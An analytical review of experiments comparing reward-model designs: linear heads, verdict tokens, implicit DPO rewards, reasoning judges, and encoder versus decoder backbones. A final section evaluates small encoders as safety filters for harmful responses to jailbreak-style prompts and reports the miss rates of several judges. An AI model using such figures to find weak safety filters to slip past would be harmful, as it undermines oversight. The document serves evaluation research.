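*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much the offsets matter in practice. Six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each selected the top 30% from a pool of responses to many prompts, and the selections were compared by their average human helpfulness rating, on a scale from 0 to 4. Random selection would average 2.83, and selection by raw score averaged 3.20 to 3.33. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, kept every ranking within a prompt intact but lowered the average rating for all six models, by 0.07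 to 0.33 points. For the three models trained only on preference pairs, the drop was 0.15 to 0.33 points. The offsets that their training loss did not constrain therefore still held useful information about which prompts had good answers.

Training can also add such information directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned matched models on human ratings, with and without a term that ties each prompt's average score to its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model without the term ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3%), but the model with the term selected responses rated 0.12 points higher. A benchmark that compares answers only within prompts would therefore have ranked the worse filter higher.

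## Experiments that change the readout and keep the backbone

A judge's scoring formula can guarantee that it ignores the order of two answers, but finding out whether it picks the better one on unfamiliar data takes an experiment. The cleanest design trains two judges from the same pretrained network on the same preference data and changes only how they produce a score. None of the studies below does this perfectly, but together they show no consistent advantage for a verdict token over a linear head. The larger gains come from features that tend to accompany the token, above all written reasoning before the verdict.

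### Linear heads and implicit rewards

The tightest control is in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which compares two ways of scoring a response with the same language model. The explicit reward model is the usual scalar one, with a linear head on the hidden state at the end of the response. The implicit reward model has no head. Its score measures how much more likely the response has become since training began:

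r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where π is the trained model, π_ref is the same model before training, and β is a fixed scaling factor. Rafailov and colleagues derived this reward for direct preference optimization (DPO), so any model trained with DPO is also an implicit reward model. Both types train on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. An implicit reward model is not a generative judge, though. It uses the probability of the response itself, while a generative judge uses the probability of a verdict about the response.

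Earlier studies had found that implicit models rank unfamiliar responses less accurately than models with a linear head, even though the two are very similar. Razin and colleagues traced the difference to the output layer. A language model, which is what an implicit model uses to score responses, stores a separate vector for each token and scores a candidate next token by multiplying that token's vector with the current hidden state. A linear head applies a single vector to every response, so when training changes that vector, the scores of all responses with similar hidden states move together, whatever words they use. In an implicit model, changing the vectors for "yes" and "no" leaves the vectors for "sure" and "never" unchanged.

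Suppose a model gives the one-word answers "yes", "sure", "no" and "never" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. One small training step raises the raw score of "yes" by one unit and lowers that of "no" by one unit. The probabilities must still sum to one, so every log-probability also drops by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 units. Overall, the log-probability of "yes" rises by 0.8 units, that of "no" falls by 1.2, and those of "sure" and "never" each fall by 0.2. The step has made "sure" less likely even though it means the same as "yes", and the implicit reward is still the same for "sure" and "never".

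Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this under the simplifying assumptions that the hidden states stay frozen and every training response is one token long. Both models then fit the training set perfectly. On pairs of tokens that never appeared as training responses, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 50%, however good the hidden states are, because its two rewards are always tied. After training, the explicit model correctly ranks at least the pairs that the max-margin separator does. This separator is the direction that splits chosen from rejected training responses by the widest margin. The explicit model's success on new words therefore depends on how well the pretrained network already arranges responses by meaning.

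In a calculation for longer responses, one training step with a linear head raises the reward of a response outside the training set if its hidden state is more closely aligned with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. With an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. The reward of a paraphrase of the chosen response can fall when it uses different words in places where either word would fit.

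A small experiment produced this reversal with all the weights free to change. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Chosen responses agreed, as in "In my view, the answer is yes", and rejected ones disagreed. Across four backbones of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On rewordings such as "My response would be certainly", the explicit models still scored 100%. The implicit models scored about 2%, which is so far below chance that they must have learned to prefer the wrong response in the reworded pairs.

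For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained judges from six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat preferences. GPT-4.1 reworded the test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. Other tests used mathematics and code. A second round of training used 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. They also trained a third kind of judge. It receives the prompt, one response and a question about whether the answer is correct, and its score is the probability of the token "Yes". The table gives average accuracies in percent.

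| Training data | Test | Linear head | "Yes" token | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | the same, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | mathematics and code | 62.1 | 61.6 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | held-out RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
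| RewardMATH | chat and code | 50.5 | 56.3 | 51.7 |

When both were trained on UltraFeedback, the linear head beat the implicit model in all 18 combinations of backbone and random seed, both on the held-out responses and on their English rewordings. Razin and colleagues attribute the gap on held-out responses to the same cause, since new responses to chat prompts mostly express familiar kinds of content in new words.

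The implicit model matched or beat the linear head when the subject changed. After chat training, it scored 73.7% on RewardBench mathematics, against 51.3% for the linear head, and 83.0% on code, against 75.4%. The two tied on RewardMATH. Razin and colleagues don't explain this advantage. It narrows the claim in their paper's title, because implicit models handle new wording poorly but don't do poorly on everything outside the training data.

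### Other explanations for the gap

Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can learn to rank answers correctly without learning to write solutions. It can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If the original model solves a problem once in a billion attempts and δ equals β, the trained model could rank answers perfectly and still solve the problem fewer than three times in a billion. Some researchers had suggested that implicit models have a harder task, because raising the reward for a correct answer makes the model more likely to write that answer, and writing a solution can be much harder than checking one. The proof shows that they don't need to learn this harder task.

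They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check and, unless P equals NP, hard to find in general. An implicit model built on Pythia, a small open language model with a billion parameters, picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. But the implicit model produced no valid routes when asked to write one.

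Two other differences could still have explained the weakness on new wording. An implicit reward adds up contributions from every token of the response, while a linear head uses only the last hidden state. An implicit reward also subtracts the log-probability under the original model. With Llama-3.1-8B as the backbone, a linear head over the average of all the response's hidden states behaved like an ordinary linear head, and an implicit model without the subtraction behaved like an ordinary implicit model. That leaves the token-by-token output layer as the best-supported cause.

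### A verdict token in place of the head

The "Yes" column is the relevant one for choosing between a linear head and a generative judge. After chat training, the "Yes" token and the linear head scored within half a point of each other on reworded responses and on new subjects, and the linear head led by 3.8 points on held-out chat. After mathematics training, the linear head led by 7 points on RewardBench mathematics. The "Yes" token led by 5.8 points on chat and code, although both were close to guessing on chat.

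These gaps are hard to interpret. Each test set has only 200 pairs, which gives a sampling error of about 3 points, and averaging over backbones doesn't remove it because all of them are tested on the same pairs. The two judges were also trained with different losses. The linear head trained on differences between chosen and rejected responses, while the other judge learned to output "Yes" for each chosen response and "No" for each rejected one.

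There is a simple reason to expect a near tie. If h is the last hidden state and v_yes and v_no are the vectors of the two tokens, then

log-odds of "Yes" over "No" = (v_yes − v_no) · h.

This is a linear function of one hidden state, like the output of a linear head. A bare verdict token is therefore a linear head with pretrained starting weights, whose input ends with a question. Those starting weights may well matter, because a chat model can often answer such a question before any fine-tuning, while an untrained head gives meaningless scores. Training may therefore disturb the backbone less with a verdict token. But the verdict token can't extract anything from the hidden state that a linear head couldn't. Razin and colleagues also found that a training step changes the "Yes" probability mainly through hidden states, which is why this judge handled rewording about as well as the linear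 head.

The linear head and the "Yes" token differed in the gap between the two scores in a pair, as well as in accuracy. For mathematics-trained judges tested on chat and code, the gap relative to the spread of all scores in the test set was 0.76 for the linear head and 0.25 for the "Yes" token. The smaller gap would produce a weaker update in training methods that keep the scale of the reward, which GRPO does not.

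### Comparing two answers at once

*GRAM* seems to contradict the near tie. It trained linear-head and generative judges from the same Llama chat models on up to 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference data. It tested them on 1,000 held-out pairs, on RewardBench, and on HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The "text loss" rows are for linear heads that were also trained on next-token prediction.

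| Backbone | Judge | Held-out | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | linear head | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama 8B | linear head with text loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Llama 8B | verdict token | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3B | linear head | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3B | linear head with text loss | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3B | verdict token | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |

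The plain linear head scored 2.5 to 3 points higher on familiar data, and the verdict token scored about 6 points higher on RewardBench at both sizes. *GRAM* concludes that generative judges generalize better. Its test sets are much larger than those Razin and colleagues used. The question is which part of the generative design causes the improvement.

An equation in *GRAM* helps to answer it. If "A" and "B" are the only possible verdicts, and z_A and z_B are their raw scores, the loss for a pair in which A is better is

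loss = −log sigmoid(z_A − z_B).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the difference between two token scores in place of the difference between two rewards. So the two judges have the same loss, and by the argument above their readouts are nearly equivalent. Their inputs differ, however. The linear-head judge scores each answer alone, while the generative judge computes z_A − z_B from one hidden state that depends on both answers. The generative judge also averages its results over both orders of the answers.

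The first study used the "Yes" token to score one response at a time and found no consistent gain over a linear head. *GRAM* used a verdict token to compare two responses and gained 6 points on RewardBench. One possible explanation for both results is that direct comparison generalizes better and the token itself contributes little.

Another possible explanation is the amount of training data. The first study used at most 2,000 pairs, and a run with 400,000 gives a new head far more opportunity to distort the backbone. *GRAM* attributes the result to overfitting, on the grounds that the linear head gets a strong, simple training signal, while longer and more varied inputs make the generative task harder. At 8 billion parameters, the text loss, which counteracts such distortion, closed more than half of the RewardBench gap and gave the best held-out score of the three judges. At 3 billion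 parameters, however, it made the linear head worse on every test, so overfitting can't be the full explanation either.

Other training choices matter about as much as the readout. The complete *GRAM* method first trains the judge to write pairs of responses, without preference labels, and then trains it on preferences with slightly softened targets. With the verdict token and input unchanged, this raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's RewardBench score from 80.0% to 85.1%, nearly as large a gain as replacing the linear head with the verdict token.

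The generative judges also did better when their scores guided a policy. *GRAM* used PPO to train policies against several judges and tested them on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 picks between a policy's answers and a baseline system's. The starting policy won 4.6% of comparisons. Training raised this to 5.3% with the linear head with text loss, 6.8% with the plain verdict-token judge, and 12.6% with the complete method. However, the generative judge's reward during PPO was relative to a reference response. *GRAM* suggests that this relative reward, as well as better generalization, may explain the advantage.

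### Adding written reasoning

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar pattern a year earlier, and also tested judges that reason before giving a verdict. All of its judges started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was a standard Bradley-Terry model. Another, GenRM, output only a verdict token. PairRM received both responses but scored them with a trained head. STaR-DPO wrote an analysis before its verdict, and was trained on its own sampled analyses, using DPO to favor those that led to the right verdict over those that didn't.

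After training on UltraFeedback, all four judges scored about 73–74% on held-out pairs. On RewardBench, GenRM scored 78.9% and STaR-DPO 81.9%. PairRM is the useful control because it shares GenRM's pairwise input but not its readout. GenRM did better than PairRM on the chat and reasoning parts of RewardBench but worse on safety. Pairwise input therefore doesn't explain every difference between a verdict token and a head, but the token has no clear overall advantage when both judges receive both answers.

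The reasoning judge's lead over GenRM depends on majority voting. It scored 81.9% by voting over 32 sampled analyses, and Mahan and colleagues report that voting adds 3.8 points on RewardBench. A single analysis would therefore score about 78%, no better than GenRM. GenRM's figure also comes from 32 samples, but they are all drawn from one distribution over "A" and "B", so voting mostly recovers the more likely letter. On general chat data, then, written reasoning needed much more computation to outperform a judge that outputs only a letter.

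Without fine-tuning, the same network depended much more on reasoning. As a bare classifier it scored 52.3% on UltraFeedback, barely above guessing, but with written reasoning and voting it scored 67.8%. On RewardBench the figures were 60.6% and 75.2%. Preference training then raised the bare classifier above those reasoning scores on both benchmarks. The result of comparing thinking and non-thinking judges can therefore depend heavily on whether the non-thinking judge has been trained for the task.

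Reasoning helped more when the task itself required it. Mahan and colleagues repeated the experiment with UltraInteract, which consists of step-by-step work in mathematics, code and logic. On held-out pairs the explicit reward models were ahead, with about 94% against 90.2% for STaR-DPO. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the order reversed:

| Judge | RewardBench reasoning |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | below 50% |
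| GenRM (bare verdict token) | 70.8% |
| Untrained model with written reasoning | 76.6% |
| STaR-DPO (trained written reasoning) | 87.2% |

Voting added about 5 points in this experiment, so a single analysis from STaR-DPO would still be more than 10 points ahead of GenRM. The Bradley-Terry model was nearly perfect on data like its training data but worse than chance on another benchmark for similar skills, which suggests that it had learned cues specific to UltraInteract. GenRM generalized much better from the same training pairs, but it also received both answers at once.

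Writing out its reasoning does not by itself guarantee that a judge will be reliable. A judge trained only to imitate its own successful analyses scored 67.4% on UltraFeedback, no better than the untrained model. Another learned from explanations that a model had written after being told the right verdict. It matched STaR-DPO on held-out pairs but fell below the untrained model on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that these explanations differed too much from what the judge would write on its own. All three judges write before they decide, and the differences between them come from training.

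### Separating reasoning from reinforcement learning

Many reasoning judges also train with reinforcement learning, while the classifiers they outperform train on fixed labels. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of reasoning from that of the training method, using judges that assess individual steps of mathematical solutions. To label a step without human annotators, it sampled 16 completions from the solution before and after the step, and called the step good if the rate of correct final answers stayed above a set fraction of its earlier value. Judges trained with reinforcement learning earned a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

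The judges' task on ProcessBench was to find the first wrong step in a solution. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with correct final answers and accuracy on solutions with incorrect final answers, so a judge that approves every step scores zero.

| Judge | Training | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | fixed labels | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Verdict only | reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
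| Reasoning, then verdict | imitation of successful samples | 23.1 | not reported |
| Reasoning, then verdict | reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

At 7 billion parameters, the reasoning judge scores 25 points higher than the ordinary classifier. Switching the verdict-only judge to reinforcement learning accounts for 12.2 of those points, and reasoning adds the other 12.6. At 1.5 billion parameters, reinforcement learning adds 10.2 points and reasoning only 1.9. Xiong and colleagues say reasoning helps the larger judge more because a stronger backbone has more reasoning ability to draw on. When they stopped balancing the numbers of good and bad steps in the training data, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge fell from 60.5 to 47.9, the same score as the judge without reasoning.

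This experiment can't be used to compare heads with verdict tokens, because Xiong and colleagues call both "discriminative". They argue that a judge that outputs only a verdict token is functionally a classifier, even if it is a language model. Other papers would call the same judge generative, and this difference in labels explains some of the apparent disagreement in the literature.

The gap between judges also narrowed when they guided a policy's work. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter policy wrote solutions in segments, and a judge rejected bad segments so that the policy could try again. The policy alone solved 73.3% of the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test. It solved 76.7% with the classifier trained on fixed labels and 79.0% with the reasoning judge. The reasoning judge's lead over the classifier was therefore 2.3 points, compared with 25 points on ProcessBench.

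In RLAIF, a judge that reasons before giving its verdict also needs repeated sampling to give a graded reward. Eight votes per step raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter judges by only 1.3 to 2.2 points, so most of the benefit of repeated sampling would have to come from the graded score. A one-pass decision head avoids this extra computation, and Agnihotri and Kapoor tested one on a fixed backbone during policy training.

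### Why one pass may be too short

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why written reasoning could help where a different readout doesn't. The paper studies critics, the networks that PPO uses to predict the expected final reward of a partly written response. A conventional critic has a linear head and makes its prediction in one pass. The paper's critic writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10.

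A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one pass performs a fixed number of sequential steps, however hard the question. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a single pass can only solve problems in a complexity class called TC⁰, and making the network larger doesn't change this. Computing expected rewards can be as hard as any problem in P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and most theorists believe that P is larger than TC⁰. Each token the transformer writes adds another pass that builds on the previous ones, and with enough tokens it can solve any problem in P.

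This argument applies equally to a linear head and a bare verdict token, since both get a single pass. It is therefore compatible with the strong results for linear heads in the first study, where every competitor also worked without written reasoning. The argument concerns the hardest cases, though. One pass may still be enough to tell a helpful chat response from an unhelpful one, and the UltraFeedback results of Mahan and colleagues suggest that it often is.

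Shan and colleagues then trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often Qwen3-8B-Base would finish a partial mathematical solution correctly. They repeated each setup with ten random seeds. The one-pass critics had similar errors at every size, and their results varied sharply from seed to seed. The reasoning critics improved with size and varied less between seeds. Shan and colleagues also report that reasoning critics generalize better out of distribution.

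The reasoning critics differed from the conventional critics in more than the number of passes. They first learned from analyses written by GPT-5 and then trained with reinforcement learning, and they scored whole segments, while the conventional critics scored single tokens. In the full method, their prompt also states the policy's size and recent success rate. A critic's task also differs from a judge's, because a critic has to predict whether a particular policy will succeed. GPT-5 did this poorly without information about the policy, so skill at judging finished answers doesn't guarantee skill at predicting success.

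## Experiments that compare bidirectional encoders with decoder models

All the judges in the readout experiments had decoder backbones, so those results don't show whether a bidirectional encoder would do better or worse. The argument for encoders is that a judge only has to classify text, and bidirectional attention suits classification. This argument is hard to test because the available encoders and decoders usually also differ in size and pretraining.

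### Matched pairs of encoders and decoders

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) removed most of these differences in *Seq vs Seq*. They trained the Ettin suite, which has an encoder and a decoder at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in a pair have the same number of layers and the same width, and were trained on the same data, up to 2 trillion tokens. The encoder has bidirectional attention and learned to fill in masked tokens, while the decoder has a causal mask and learned to predict the next token. Weller and colleagues also converted each finished model into the other type with another 50 billion tokens of training.

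The main classification test was MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives accuracy in percent after fine-tuning.

| Size | Encoder | Decoder | Decoder converted to encoder | Encoder converted to decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 79.5 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| 32M | 83.4 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 82.6 |
| 68M | 87.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.8 |
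| 150M | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| 400M | 91.3 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| 1B | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 90.5 |

The encoder leads at every size, by 1.9 to 3.6 points, and the 150-million-parameter encoder beats the 400-million-parameter decoder.

The results for the converted models suggest that this lead comes from the long pretraining and not from the direction of attention during classification. Converting a decoder into an encoder changed its accuracy by less than a point at every size. Converting an encoder into a decoder lowered its accuracy by 0.7 to 2.4 points, but it still beat the model trained as a decoder from the start. So a developer who removes the causal mask from a chat model and trains it a little further may gain little. Ettin always pairs bidirectional attention with the masked-word objective, so its results can't show which of the two produces the benefit.

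The result may also depend on the amount of pretraining. Weller and colleagues note that *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with 100 billion tokens. In that paper, starting with next-word prediction and then switching to masked-word prediction worked better in almost all cases. Weller and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training tokens, since next-word prediction provides a training signal at every token and masking provides one only at some.

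None of these experiments tests reward modeling. MNLI items are pairs of short texts with a definite label, while a judge often has to choose between two long, fluent answers. Judging can also draw on abilities in which decoders are stronger. At 400 million parameters, the Ettin decoder correctly answered 18.3% of TriviaQA's factual questions and the encoder 6.4%, although encoders are poorly suited to producing text. At 1 billion parameters, the decoder solved 32.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 18.9% for the encoder converted to a decoder.

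The suite also stops at 1 billion parameters, well below the 7 or 8 billion of many current judges. Weller and colleagues expect that a 3-billion-parameter encoder would beat the larger decoders that top today's text-embedding leaderboards, but they did not train one. The gap on MNLI was smaller at 1 billion parameters than at 400 million, but this may not be a trend, because both 1-billion-parameter models saw only a third of the training data.

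### Encoders trained on preference pairs

TinyRM addresses the question more directly, because Pan trained encoders on preference data and tested them on RewardBench. The table includes the scores by domain, with the benchmark's easy and hard chat sets combined in the chat column.

| Judge | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM 400M, three specialists | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
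| TinyRM 150M, three specialists | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| TinyRM 400M, one general model | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, 400M | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70B decoder | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

Pan trained each specialist on pairs from its own domain, with its own instruction and number of frozen layers. A single model of the same size trained on all the data scored 75.6%, less than the specialists with 150 million parameters. Averaging the specialists' weights didn't produce a good general model either. A policy in RLAIF usually trains on a mixture of prompts, so a developer using the specialists would need a way to send each prompt to the right one. The 75.6% score is more relevant for a general-purpose judge.

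OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, built its DeBERTa judge to score one answer at a time, yet the judge beats the TinyRM chat specialist by 4 points on chat. Pan suggests that open decoders do well on chat because they have already had conversational training, and found that one epoch of such training raised the TinyRM score to 83.9%. The DeBERTa judge's main weakness is reasoning. Its bidirectional attention does not explain this, because TinyRM is also an encoder, and the Bradley-Terry decoder that Mahan and colleagues trained on reasoning data also did worse than guessing on reasoning.

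TinyRM nearly matches a 70-billion-parameter decoder on reasoning and safety, but it has the advantage of seeing both answers at once. Pan did not train a decoder on the same pairs and left the effect of each training technique to later work. Pan also reports no test with the answers swapped, which matters because bidirectional attention alone doesn't make a verdict independent of order.

RewardBench 2 would be a harder test, but none of the encoder studies in this section reports a score on it. TinyRM's input has room for only two answers, so on most prompts the good answer would have to beat three others in separate comparisons. If a judge got each comparison right with probability 0.864 and its errors were independent, it would get all three right 64% of the time. This estimate is rough because errors on one prompt are rarely independent and the newer prompts are harder.

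### Encoders that receive written explanations

Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model-Based Judging Reward Modeling through Scaling Comprehension Boundaries*, make the strongest claim for encoders. Their judge, ESFP-RM, combines a masked language model with a text generator, and they report that it outperforms decoder judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It scores a response in four steps:

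1. A decoder from the OPT family receives the prompt, the response and the label "yes". It writes 50 to 80 words on why the response is helpful, honest and harmless.
2. The same decoder receives the label "no" and writes why the response is unhelpful, deceptive and harmful.
3. BERT or DeBERTa receives the prompt, the response, a question about whether the answer is correct, a masked slot for "Yes" or "No", and one of the two explanations. It returns the probability of "Yes". A second pass uses the other explanation.
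4. The higher of the two probabilities becomes the reward.

If the probability of "Yes" is 0.70 with the favourable explanation and 0.35 with the unfavourable one, the reward is the larger value, 0.70. It would still be 0.70 if a better criticism lowered the second probability to 0.05. The unfavourable explanation can therefore raise the reward but never lower it, which is an odd property for a reward that training will push upward.

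Ning and colleagues base their argument for this design on natural language inference, the kind of task that MNLI tests. They point out that inference and reward modeling both assign a score to a pair of texts, and conclude that better comprehension should make a better judge. As support, they report that a model's confidence about inference closely predicted its "preference" confidence on 800 items from the inference dataset e-SNLI, with an R² of 0.85 to 0.90. But the preference task was the same question about the same sentences, with the entailed ones defined as preferred and "Yes" in place of "entailment", so the correlation is weak evidence about preferences between chatbot answers.

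They then compared four models on e-SNLI, with the following accuracies in percent.

| Model | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (decoder) | 63.2 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (decoder) | 65.7 | 78.1 |
| BERT (encoder) | 51.8 | 90.2 |
| DeBERTa (encoder) | 59.8 | 92.3 |

Adding an explanation raises BERT's score by 38 points and Llama 3's by 9. The more of the answer the explanation contains, the less these gains show about comprehension. In the reward model, the generator writes one explanation for each label regardless of the truth, so having both doesn't directly reveal which label is right. For e-SNLI, however, the appendix shows only one explanation per item. In its example, the premise describes a woman with a big grin, the hypothesis is that she is very happy, and the explanation, "a grin suggests happiness", nearly states the correct label. The paper doesn't identify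 the source of these explanations. e-SNLI includes explanations by people who knew the correct label, and if Ning and colleagues used those, a high score would mostly show that BERT can extract an answer from a hint.

The low scores without explanations are also suspicious. In the tests by Weller and colleagues, BERT-large reached 86.3% on MNLI after fine-tuning. A score of 51.8% on a similar task suggests that Ning and colleagues used BERT without fine-tuning it for natural language inference. The experiment would then show only that an untuned encoder answers questions poorly, which is a much weaker claim than that encoders are limited in what they can learn.

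To test preference judgments on unfamiliar data, Ning and colleagues used RMB, a reward-model benchmark with separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts, and SHP, a collection of human preferences between answers to questions on 18 subjects. The table shows results for both encoders and for the better backbone of each type of decoder judge.

| Judge | RMB helpful | RMB harmless | SHP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
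| Bradley-Terry, Qwen2.5 7B | 55.4 | 67.0 | 53.6 | 58.7 |
| Generative, Llama 3.1 8B | 53.1 | 64.4 | 51.9 | 56.5 |
| Generative with explanation, Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 68.3 | 51.5 | 58.0 |
| BERT without explanation | 45.8 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 |
| DeBERTa without explanation | 52.6 | 60.1 | 50.9 | 54.5 |
| ESFP-RM, BERT | 59.1 | 68.1 | 53.9 | 60.4 |
| ESFP-RM, DeBERTa | 61.4 | 69.1 | 52.8 | 61.1 |

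ESFP-RM with DeBERTa beats the best Bradley-Terry model by 2.4 points on average, and nearly all of that gain comes from the helpfulness part of RMB. On SHP, it scores slightly lower, but every judge model is within 4 points of chance on that benchmark.

The two encoders without explanations have the lowest averages of any judge in the study. Explanations written by a decoder add 6.6 points for DeBERTa and 9.8 for BERT. The experiment therefore supports combining a decoder with an encoder, but gives no evidence that an encoder judges better by itself. The combination also loses much of an encoder's speed, since the generator must write two paragraphs for every response. Ning and colleagues varied the generator from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and found that the benefit levelled off quickly, so a fairly small generator may be enough.

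Ning and colleagues don't make clear which models had any preference training in their results on unfamiliar data. In their main policy experiments, they call the ESFP-RM "untrained" and show the effect of fine-tuning separately. If the encoders without explanations were also untrained, their poor scores don't apply to encoders that a developer would train for the job, and TinyRM is a better guide to those.

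In the policy experiments, Ning and colleagues used PPO to train Llama-3.1-8B policies against each judge. GPT-4o then compared each policy's responses with those of a policy trained against a Bradley-Terry reward model. The table gives wins, ties and losses per 100 prompts, followed by the win rate excluding ties.

| Judge used as reward | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
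| ESFP-RM, DeBERTa | 33 / 46 / 21 (61.1%) | 30 / 51 / 19 (61.2%) | 69 / 2 / 29 (70.4%) |
| Generative with explanation, Llama | 32 / 40 / 28 (53.3%) | 27 / 55 / 18 (60.0%) | 66 / 5 / 29 (69.5%) |
| Generative, Llama | 28 / 47 / 25 (52.8%) | 24 / 54 / 22 (52.2%) | 57 / 22 / 21 (73.1%) |
| DeBERTa without explanation | 19 / 54 / 27 (41.3%) | 19 / 59 / 22 (46.3%) | 52 / 19 / 29 (64.2%) |

About half of the dialogue comparisons are ties, so a win rate of 61.1% means 12 more wins than losses per 100 comparisons. With 54 decided comparisons, the sampling error is 6 to 7 points. The figures are averages over eight rounds, which would reduce the error to between 2 and 3 points if each round used fresh prompts, but they don't show how much retraining the policies would change the result. ESFP-RM's lead over the generative judge with explanations is 8 points on helpfulness and about 1 point on each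 of the other tasks.

On summaries, the ranking depends on how one counts ties. The plain generative judge leads ESFP-RM by 73.1% to 70.4% when ties are left out, but trails it by 68% to 70% when each tie counts as half a win.

### Encoders as safety judges

Safety filtering suits a small classifier because it requires yes-or-no decisions on large volumes of text. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, fine-tuned the Ettin encoders with 150 and 400 million parameters to detect harmful responses. They collected 563,216 prompt–response pairs from 16 language models under several kinds of adversarial prompting. A panel of seven decoder judges labelled each response by majority vote. Two were versions of LlamaGuard, a decoder fine-tuned for safety classification, and the other five were prompted chat models.

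The final test used 42,899 responses from four recent models to prompts from two other benchmarks, JailbreakBench and AILuminate. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are labeled harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the judge flags). The miss rate is one minus recall.

| Judge | F1 | Precision | Miss rate | Items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.767 | 0.743 | 20.8% | 5.1% |
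| SorryBench prompt, GPT-4o-mini | 0.706 | 0.585 | 11.2% | 7.3% |
| JailbreakBench prompt, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.615 | 0.781 | 49.3% | 3.1% |
| Ettin 150M | 0.547 | 0.519 | 42.2% | 4.8% |
| Ettin 400M | 0.449 | 0.304 | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 0.385 | 0.440 | 65.8% | 3.5% |
| Claude Judge prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.319 | 0.190 | 0.6% | 25.1% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0.309 | 0.236 | 55.3% | 9.1% |

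Both encoders have a higher F1 than either LlamaGuard model and a lower F1 than the three best prompted judges. The smaller encoder has the higher F1 of the two, but the larger one misses far fewer harmful items. This difference seems to come mostly from their thresholds. They separate harmful from safe items about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.939 for the smaller and 0.929 for the larger, but the thresholds that Jeon and colleagues chose on validation data make the larger one flag almost three times as many items.

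The encoders have a much clearer advantage in speed. On the same machine, processing eight conversations at a time, the smaller encoder handled 245 conversations a second, the larger one 101, and LlamaGuard 4 just 1.3. LlamaGuard 4 has 12 billion parameters, 80 times as many as the smaller encoder, so most of the gap probably comes from size, not attention.

A more basic problem with the accuracy figures is how the test data was labelled. Jeon and colleagues took the labels from the two benchmarks, and they state that these labels apply to the prompts and that nobody labelled the responses. If a model refuses a harmful request, its response is safe, but a prompt-level label would still count it as harmful. Scoring against that label would mark a judge wrong for correctly passing the refusal and right for flagging it because of the prompt alone.

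The reported numbers don't fit that description either. Multiplying precision by the share of flagged items and dividing by recall gives the share of items labelled harmful, which is below 5% for every judge in the table. Half of JailbreakBench's 200 behaviours are harmful, and those 100 alone would be about 7% of the 1,400 source prompts. The labels must therefore differ from the paper's description of them, so it's hard to know what the F1 scores measure. Comparisons between judges on the same labels may still be somewhat informative, but I would not choose an architecture based on them.

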